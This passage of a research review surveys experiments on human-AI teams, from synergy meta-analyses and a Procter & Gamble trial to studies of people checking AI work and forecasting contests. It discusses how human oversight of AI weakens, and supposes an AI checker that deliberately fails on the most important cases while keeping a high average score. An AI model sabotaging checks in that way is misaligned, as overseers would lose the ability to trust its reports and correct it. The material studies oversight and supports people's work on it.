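When people were better at the task than the AI, the teams did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Yet this was also when working with the AI raised people's scores the most (g = 0.74). An experiment that only compares people with AI to people without it will therefore look most successful where the AI would have done better by itself.

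The review illustrates this with two tasks from a single set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. They used the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The people who looked at birds did much better with the AI's help, even though it was worse at the task than they were. The people who looked at hotel reviews were barely better than chance on their own. They improved by 14 points with the AI but would have gained 4 more by accepting all its answers. These results fit the review's hypothesis that people who are good at a task are better than others at judging when to trust themselves.

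The usual arrangement, in which the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, probably contributed too. More than 95 per cent of the systems in the review worked this way. A person who is good at the task can then ignore bad advice, but a less skilled person can reject good advice. The 4 points lost on the hotel reviews came from giving people the final say.

According to the review, improvement over the human alone can be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's aims conflict with human values. In those cases, the goal is the best result possible with a person still involved in the decision, and the experiments suggest that AI usually improves on what the person would achieve alone.

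### The 2026 update

The 2026 update covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents did most of the reviewing. They followed citations to and from a set of known studies and found 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 of these based on the title and abstract, then 420 after checking the full text. They then extracted the scores, sample sizes and features of each experiment.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a model from a different developer check samples of 30. It agreed with 90 per cent of the first decisions about relevance and 83 per cent of the decisions after full reading, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. They call their own checks a sanity check because the samples were small and nobody independent carried them out. Models from different developers could also make the same mistakes.

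Teams did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.35. The loss is less certain than the gain because it comes from only 54 experiments. It shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight with unusual results. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains. That can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

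Results varied widely around both averages. Vaccaro and colleagues report a heterogeneity of over 90 per cent for each, which means that nearly all the variation comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. In the table, the team beat the better partner by 9 points on birds and lost to it by 4 on hotel reviews, so the average gain of 2.5 points describes neither task. Similarly, a g of −0.35 doesn't predict what would happen in any given hospital or law firm, but it is evidence against assuming that adding a person to a system will by itself improve it.

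Teams improved more on people's own performance in experiments where the AI was the stronger partner, as in the earlier review. The improvement was also larger where the AI explained its answers and where the participants were not crowdworkers (people paid online to do small tasks). When people and AI did different parts of the job, teams tended to do better compared with both people alone and the better partner alone.

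These patterns are tentative. The features tend to occur together, so an experiment that divides the work may also use a different kind of task or more skilled participants. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not correct for having tested many features, which makes it more likely that some of the patterns arose by chance.

### Did the experiments give people a fair trial?

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the typical experiment stops people from learning how to work with AI. It re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study was one session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included experiments with such feedback. Without it, people had little chance of discovering when the AI was reliable.

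When the AI explained its answers and people got feedback, teams did better than the better partner working alone (g = 0.30). When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, teams did worse than that partner (g = −0.31). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the actual outcomes. This might be why the 2024 review found no overall benefit from explanations.

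The evidence for a gain is weak. The figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and its range of uncertainty runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the original studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who provided feedback may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, and they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

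Learning also doesn't necessarily produce synergy. In three studies with detailed enough records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to go along with an AI that was better than they were, if they had useful signals to learn from. This brings the team's score closer to the AI's, but a person who always agrees with the AI adds nothing to the result. For the team to do better than the AI, the person has to learn which of its answers to reject.

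People in many jobs get poor feedback on their decisions. A doctor may not find out for years whether a diagnosis was right, and an official who turns down an application may never find out. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning. People who check AI's work for safety face the same problem, because they may have no correct answers to compare it with.

Berger and colleagues cite another criticism from Hullman and others, who argue that many experiments don't give participants enough information to identify the right answer, even if they reason perfectly. If so, the results reflect the design of the experiment more than human judgement. This weakens the claim that people are inherently bad partners for AI, though it doesn't show how well they would do in a better experiment.

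Most of the earlier experiments also divided the work badly, or not at all. The person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance. Their average g against the better partner was 0.22, but the uncertainty range (−0.42 to 0.87) is far too wide to tell whether dividing the work helped. The more favourable result in the 2026 update somewhat supports Licklider's idea that people and computers should do different parts of the work. But the division has to change as the machine improves, and the person's part may shrink each time.

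Creative work also looked more promising than decisions. In the 2024 review, teams that produced open-ended work, such as a text or a picture, had a g of 0.19 against the better partner working alone, compared with −0.27 for teams that chose between fixed options. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain on creative work was not. The review suggests that a person can supply the main idea while the AI fills in routine details.

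The 2026 update points to another explanation. In these experiments, generative AI was much better than people at making decisions but only about as good at creative tasks. Teams may do better at creative work partly because AI is not yet far better than people at it. If so, the teams' advantage would shrink as AI improved.

### New products at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment that tested creative work in a more realistic setting, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. It analysed 791 of the company's professionals, 776 of whom gave complete data. Between May and July 2024, participants spent a day developing products and other ideas for their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an AI tool built on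 GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing how the participants had worked.

Compared with individuals who had no AI, pairs without AI did better by 0.24 standard deviations, individuals with AI by 0.37, and pairs with AI by 0.39. So one person with AI produced work at least as good as two people without it. AI also made up for some missing expertise. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

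Adding a second person to one who already had AI hardly changed the average quality of proposals, but it seemed to matter more for the very best ones. About 6 per cent of individuals without AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 15 per cent of pairs with AI. Individuals with AI were not clearly more likely to do so than individuals without it.

The experiment did not include proposals written by GPT-4 alone, so it shows an improvement over people alone but can't show synergy. This gap is serious because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. Their prompts and judgement may have improved the text, or the model might have scored just as well on its own from the written brief. A manager could also read the figures as a reason to put one employee on a job that used to take two.

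Using AI may also have made people worse at choosing between options, which is the part of the work that Licklider expected to remain human. Each individual or pair produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have flattered people's first thoughts, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not developed them alone. The final proposals were still better with AI, because the initial ideas were better.

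The experiment covered a single day at one company, and the models it used are now more than two years old. It is still a useful record of what people gained from early generative AI, but it provides little evidence of what people would add to current systems.

### An experiment that also tested AI alone

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) did include groups made up entirely of AI. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite", and after each guess they saw a score for how close it was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the best guess from earlier rounds passed to the next player. The study used 503 people, along with agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from June 2025. In the mixed games, each round was randomly assigned to a person or an agent, and the people did not know that AI might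 be involved.

The mixed groups had the highest average score, 87.8, and the AI groups had the lowest, 65.3. This was true synergy, because the mixed groups beat both the AI groups and the groups of people. Agents working by themselves made guesses close in meaning to the best previous one in 99 per cent of rounds, even when its score was low. In games where the word was "compass", for example, their guesses clustered around topics such as musical instruments. People were more likely to try something quite different after a poor score. Agents that then took over from a better starting point did much better than agents in the all-AI games.

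Li and colleagues also tested whether the partner had to be human. Groups that mixed Gemini with GPT-5.1 scored 72.8, while groups with only one of the models scored about 65. Two AI systems can therefore also gain from making different mistakes, though the gain was much smaller than with people.

The advantage over groups of people was mainly speed. The score averaged the best guess so far over all ten rounds, which rewards finding good words early, and the human groups had caught up by the last two rounds. The agents were also worse at the task than the people, like the AI in the bird experiment. The game shows that people can benefit from a machine that is worse than they are at a task, but it didn't test whether people could improve the results of a machine that is better.

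## Experiments on people checking AI's work

People who check an AI system's work may notice that it is not following their goals, which gives them a chance to correct or stop it. Helping a system do well at a word game gives them no control over it. Checking is still only part of control, because the person who finds a fault may have no power to correct it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI work needs and the oversight it gets. Suppose a hospital reviewer can carefully read 100 AI-written reports a week. If the software starts writing 1,000 a week, she has to skip most of them or skim them all. The gap grows even though she is as good at her job as before. Better tools for reading reports could narrow it.

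Mistakes in checking can also spread, because developers train models on people's ratings of AI answers. If raters reward answers that only look right, training will make the model better at producing them.

Checking gets harder as the work gets longer and more complex. A person can compare one figure with its source in seconds, but a long program can pass every test they think of and still contain a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes succeeded, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. They were often highly confident when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

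People also can't rely on their experience of human mistakes to guess where an AI will go wrong. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways.

### Using AI to help people judge AI

One response is to give the checkers their own AI. Researchers call this amplified oversight, and hope it will let people supervise systems that outperform them at the task. The AI can assist the person by finding evidence or pointing out possible faults, with the person then deciding. Alternatively, the person and the AI can judge separately, and a rule determines whose answer to use for each question.

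Either method makes sense only if there is a reason not to leave all the checking to AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives several. People may keep some abilities that AI lacks, and somebody has to ask them what they want as their values change. An AI checker might also sabotage the checking. This last reason doesn't require people to be more accurate than AI on average. A checker that was right 99 per cent of the time could still deliberately fail on the few cases that mattered most, with little effect on its average score.

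Earlier attempts had mixed results. Jain and colleagues report that human-AI teams using CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in AI-written code, did no better than the model alone. Their own experiments at Google DeepMind were more successful.

### Checking facts

Jain and colleagues asked paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

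The AI judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among several raters 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, with confidence of 62 per cent or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent.

A simple rule could therefore improve on both by using the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and the people's verdict otherwise. On the 280 sentences where the AI was uncertain, it got about 169 right and people got about 200 right, so the rule raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent.

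The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did much better than raters without help on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but worse on sentences it had got wrong. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments, one for each verdict, avoided this problem, but it didn't make them more accurate and gave them a lot of text to read.

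The most useful assistance showed people search results and quotations but no verdict. It raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When people with this evidence judged all 280 sentences by majority vote, accuracy was 91.3 per cent.

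The combination did better than either the people or the AI alone, so this is real complementarity, but the size of the gain is less certain. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Some raters in the final test had also taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

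In a later round, individual raters without help were right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 75.1 per cent. Seeing the evidence no longer made a clear difference to their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers call complementarity a "moving target" because the best kind of help changes when either people or the AI improve.

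### A wider range of questions

Rishub Jain, who co-led the fact-checking study, then led two follow-ups with other researchers. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long passages of text and judgements about deception. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

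Xu and colleagues excluded one of the nine sources from the tests of combined judgement because the AI got 98.3 per cent of its questions right, leaving people almost nothing to correct. On 952 of the remaining questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9 per cent. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3 per cent, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is not good evidence of any gain.

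People could rarely help, because they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The rules also missed most of these cases and kept the AI's answer at least 93 per cent of the time. On questions about deception, the AI's confidence predicted which of its answers were right no better than chance.

The researchers also tried assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. Showing people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. That was slightly above the AI's own 37.7 per cent, but about two-thirds of the gain came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

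In another form of assistance, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and left people to answer those it was unsure about. This helped with long texts, but it produced no correct answers on the 17 questions about deception. Xu and colleagues found that the smaller questions were about the subject of a conversation, and none were about whether anything in it was suspicious. People who answer only the questions an AI gives them can miss problems that those questions don't cover.

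### Almost four thousand safety-related judgements

The later follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), focused on judgements that matter for oversight. Its 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Some were about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and some about which of two replies a user had preferred. Others covered facts, reasoning, bias and whether an AI had behaved deceptively.

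For every item, the researchers collected three judgements from people without help and three from people with each of two kinds of AI assistance, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 Prolific raters. They took the most common answer in each set of three as the people's answer. The main comparisons were with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Without help, people were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. They were often right on different items:

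| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect chooser would use the people's answer whenever they were right and Sonnet was wrong. It would therefore be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent of items, and wrong only on the 22.0 per cent that both got wrong.

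If people and Sonnet had made mistakes independently, people would have been right on 62.5 per cent of the items Sonnet got wrong, or 21.7 per cent of all items. The actual figure was 12.7 per cent, because items that were hard for Sonnet also tended to be hard for people.

However, a second AI would have been less useful than the people. On the items set aside for testing, always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have been right 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for Sonnet's and people's answers. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. A less accurate judge can therefore be more useful for checking a model's work if it makes different mistakes from the model.

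### Why the choosing rules failed

A real rule doesn't know who is right. Suppose it picks the people's answer on a share a of the items where only they are right, and on a share b of the items where only Sonnet is right. Its accuracy, in per cent, is then

65.3 + 12.7a − 15.5b

For a perfect chooser, a is 1 and b is 0. A rule that finds 60 per cent of the useful corrections and wrongly overrules Sonnet on 40 per cent of the other items scores 66.7 per cent. If it wrongly overrules Sonnet on half of those other items, its score falls to 65.2 per cent, slightly worse than always trusting Sonnet.

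Shi and colleagues tested rules for combining people's answers with an AI's, based on how confident each was, in 260 settings that varied by dataset, model, type of assistance and measure of confidence. Even with the rule that turned out best in each setting, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI, whichever was more accurate. The rules did help in some settings. For example, across all test items, the best rules for combining Sonnet with unassisted people gained about 1 point, though always choosing correctly between their answers would have gained roughly 12.

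Sonnet's confidence was too weak a guide to whether its answers were right. Ranking answers by its stated confidence put a right answer above a wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The rules were especially bad at catching confident mistakes. On unsafe household tasks, for example, one rule missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked.

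Three rules were compared: one based on confidence, and two versions of a rule in which another AI read the question and then chose the judge. On the three datasets about unsafe or deceptive behaviour, where oversight matters most, about 59 per cent of the available human corrections were missed by all three rules. On the other five datasets, only 3 to 4 per cent were. Rules that recovered more human corrections also tended to discard more correct AI answers.

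### How help can remove useful corrections

Both kinds of assistance in the study were designed to avoid the problems of the earlier work. In one, Sonnet showed people up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers came in random order and without confidence scores, so that people would not just follow the AI's top answer. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It also explained how each question related to the overall task.

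With Sonnet's help, people's overall accuracy fell slightly, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The share of all items that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7 to about 7 per cent. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the person or Sonnet had it would therefore have scored about 72 per cent, down from about 78.

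Gemini's help looks like a success if one considers only the average, which rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent. For every 1,000 items, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

| People's correct answers | Without help | With Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| On 634 items Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |
| On 366 items Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| All 1,000 items | 625 | 645 |

Out of 1,000 items, people gave about 72 more correct answers where Gemini was already right and about 52 fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of 20. But only correct answers on the items Gemini got wrong could have corrected its mistakes, so losing them lowered the best score the two could achieve together. Always picking the right answer when either the person or Gemini had it would have given a score of about 714, down from 766.

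People who copied all of Sonnet's answers would score 65.3 per cent instead of 62.5 and never correct its mistakes. So a company that judged its checkers by average accuracy could conclude that an AI assistant had improved oversight when the checkers had mostly learned to agree with the AI.

The records suggest this happened partly because raters who saw several possible answers seldom picked the right one when the AI's preferred answer was wrong. On two of the datasets, they picked the right answer in only 11 and 16 per cent of these cases, even though they could not see which answer the AI preferred. On questions about culture, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions itself, so people mostly reviewed its work rather than adding their own.

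In one case, a user was worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred a reply that engaged with this concern. One of Gemini's smaller questions was which reply offered more empathetic and detailed validation. Its suggested answers favoured the other reply, which opened with generic reassurance, and all three assisted raters chose that one. Shi and colleagues describe each step as a restatement of the model's own preference, although the steps looked like careful reasoning.

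Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the dataset about bias, but Sonnet's help lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. Part of that loss may have occurred because the assistants could not search the web, whereas the AI that answered those questions alone could.

### How far the results can be trusted

The comparisons between people with and without help don't establish that the help caused the differences. Shi and colleagues collected the data in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records don't show that people were randomly assigned to each kind of help, so the groups could have differed in skill or effort. Each kind of help also came from only one model, so nobody can tell whether the method or the model was responsible. A real effect is more plausible because fact-checkers in the earlier Google DeepMind experiments were also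 less accurate where the AI was wrong when they saw its verdict and reasoning.

Most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on the questions about culture initially came from a data-processing error. The researchers' software had discarded about a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which the researchers later corrected for.

The share of items where people could help does not predict how often they could help in everyday work. Shi and colleagues picked tasks on which both people and AI made mistakes, and rejected datasets where a trial model scored 70 per cent or more. They also needed items with reliable answers to score against, which real oversight often lacks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks. The October results mainly describe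 two models from one generation, so they can't show how the pattern changes as AI improves.

All three studies used online workers. Experts might catch more errors, but the evidence is mixed. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. If an AI made 50 mistakes in 1,000 assessments, experts would, at those rates, catch 22 of the mistakes and object to 95 correct assessments.

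*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Participants checked legal requirements for rulings against parties who had not responded to a lawsuit. People working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement. Those who had its help did better than the AI on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes, but they still accepted some wrong advice on points that unassisted people had judged correctly.

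People and AI may also notice different things when they work together on a longer project. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. Between 8 and 18 per cent of all corrections came from the person catching the agents' errors. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no scientific sense, particularly in graphs. The agents also checked the person. When the person said that no data had been collected yet, an agent found the files and corrected the mistake.

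### The case that better methods could work

Shi and colleagues still think complementarity is a feasible engineering target. People corrected many of the AI's mistakes when they judged alone, so the information exists and the problem is to preserve and use it. They suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, as in the fact-checking study, or asking for a person's judgement before showing any advice. They would test both methods on cases where the AI is confident but wrong, and measure success against the better of the person and the AI. Rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's could also be trained on records of who was right, although the versions they trained gave inconsistent gains.

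The three studies give some support to this view. People and AI were 3 points apart in the October study and 7 points apart in the fact-checking study, yet only the fact-checkers and their AI made a clear gain together. That AI worked on a single type of task, and its confidence score was a good guide to its mistakes. So a better way of finding an AI's mistakes might help more than better raters would.

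But people have less to correct as AI improves, and the researchers already had trouble finding suitable tasks. They reviewed more than forty datasets, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that AI did too well on it. They rejected two datasets about monitoring AI, on which AI scored about 96 per cent. The few remaining mistakes could still be very harmful, and people would have more trouble finding them.

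*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) found that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap between the overseer and the system widens. The overseers were weaker AI systems rather than people, so the rate of decline may differ for human checkers.

Shi and colleagues leave open how complementarity will work with AI that surpasses people, but suggest that such AI may have to supply evidence, tests or smaller steps that let people judge answers they could not have produced themselves. People can already check some answers of this kind. For example, finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be extremely hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. It is much less clear how to make it similarly easy to tell, from a long record of an AI agent's actions, whether the agent was following its instructions.

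## Tests of human groups against AI in forecasting and persuasion

The raters in the checking experiments worked separately and researchers counted their votes, but Prescott's claim was about connected people, who might achieve much more together. Researchers have measured how much people gain by pooling their judgements, and in forecasting and persuasion they have also tested skilled people directly against AI.

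### Why averages beat individuals

Suppose three people guess the number of sweets in a jar that holds 1,000. They say 700, 900 and 1,250, missing by about 217 on average. The average of their guesses is 950, which misses by only 50 because the high guess partly cancels the low ones. If a false bottom had led all three to guess too high, their errors would not have cancelled, and the average would have been as far off as the typical guess.

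For a group of n people, the typical error of the average is

s × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

where s is one person's typical error and c is the correlation between any two people's errors. If s is 100, even a low correlation makes a large difference:

| People | Error if independent | Error if the correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 32 | 53 |
| 100 | 10 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 45 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the first ten people nearly halve the error, and the next 990 hardly reduce it further.

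People in real crowds share errors. Rosenberg and Willcox (2023), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study*, had 241 people estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photo. Individuals were off by 55 per cent on average, and the crowd's combined estimate was off by 25 per cent. If their errors had been independent and centred on the right answer, the combined estimate would have been off by only about 4 per cent.

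People can correct a shared error by talking, but this takes time. If 100 people each speak for one minute, the meeting lasts 100 minutes, and each person spends 99 of them listening.

### Do groups have a general ability?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to general intelligence. Woolley et al. (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores, about as much as general intelligence does for individuals. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its most intelligent member.

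Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found weak support for such a factor, which explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried, which would lower all of a group's scores together and make the tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation, though they agreed the measures needed improvement.

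Woolley also contributed to a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How well the members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did.

But Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Most of the studies were also too small to reliably detect the relationships they tested.

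Even if the factor is real, these studies compare groups with other groups, so a group that outperforms most others may still do worse than a machine. The finding that collaboration seems to matter so much is more useful for Prescott's argument, because people can change how they work together much faster than they can change their brains.

### Linking people through software

Louis Rosenberg has tried to do this with what he calls conversational swarms. His software divides a crowd into small chat groups and uses language models to pass points between them, so that people can discuss a question without all talking at once. Rosenberg works for Unanimous AI, which sells the method.

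When the 241 people discussed the gumballs this way, their joint estimate was out by 12 per cent, about half the error of the crowd's separate guesses. GPT-4 was out by 42 per cent. However, the test used only one jar and a model from 2023.

*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) describes a trial using questions from an IQ test. Individuals scored 100 on average, a statistical combination of 35 people's separate answers scored 115, and groups talking in a swarm averaged 128. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes another pilot, in which groups of 25 to 30 people picked fantasy football players over 11 weeks. The swarm did better than 66 per cent of the participants who answered a survey.

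These small studies suggest that better conversations can improve a group's answers, but the results need independent replication. Language models run the conversations, so the gain doesn't come from people alone.

AI can also help people agree. In 2024, Tessler and co-authors at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. One language model drafts statements that a group might endorse, and another predicts how much each member would like them. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants' views converged more than in discussions without the system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators,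 but it also cites several criticisms. One critic, Volpe, objects that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus.

The mediator's designers chose agreement as its goal, but a group can agree and still be wrong. A follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), defines common ground as what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. It adds that such a system could instead help people restate their own views so that others can understand them.

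Even with faster mediation, participants still have to read and write, which limits how many can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would let far more people nominally take part, but they would not hear the arguments that might have changed their minds.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting allows a fair contest because nobody knows the answers in advance. Between January and April 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament comparing ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on 99 questions. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

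The professionals beat the bots by 1.25 points, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The uncertainty range for the 1.25-point margin ran from a 2.37-point win for the bots to a 4.87-point win for the professionals. Nine of the ten professionals still earned more points than any single bot.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above that median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions had been harder for AI than those about data series such as share prices.

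The institute warns that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed record of human performance. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. A reader of an earlier ForecastBench update complained that the comparison was instead biased against AI, because a single AI had to compete with the median of many people's forecasts.

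A further problem is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for the market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 AI and human forecasters and found none that reliably beat this price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Anyone could have done about as well by copying the price, so parity on these questions is weak evidence that AI can match people without their help.

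Live market prices were hard for AI to match in another comparison too. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that occurs scores 0.04. The average forecast of a crowd of language models had about twice the Brier score of a human prediction market. An earlier study had found such a crowd about as accurate as human volunteers, but each volunteer had made only one forecast, at a fixed time. Traders can react to one another and bring in new information, which is much closer to what Prescott had in mind.

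On 5 September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The best AI came third in the spring cup. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The cup covers only four months, and the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world. It also ranks entrants separately, so it didn't test how well the leading people could have forecast as a team.

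AI could displace human forecasters without being more accurate. The newspaper reports that a prediction from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

People who want to steer events also need forecasts of what would happen if they acted differently. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Both people and AI have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which anyone trying to control AI most needs to forecast well.

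### Does adding people still improve the forecast?

A less accurate person can still improve an AI's forecast. Suppose an AI's typical error is 10 and a person's is 20, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. A simple average of their forecasts has an error of about 11, worse than the AI alone. If the AI gets 80 per cent of the weight, the error falls to about 9.

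Giving the person's forecast some weight improves on the AI's forecast only if the correlation between their errors is below the AI's error divided by the person's, which is 0.5 in this case. If the AI then halves its error to 5, the correlation has to be below 0.25. To remain useful as the AI improves, people must either improve too or make errors that are less correlated with the AI's.

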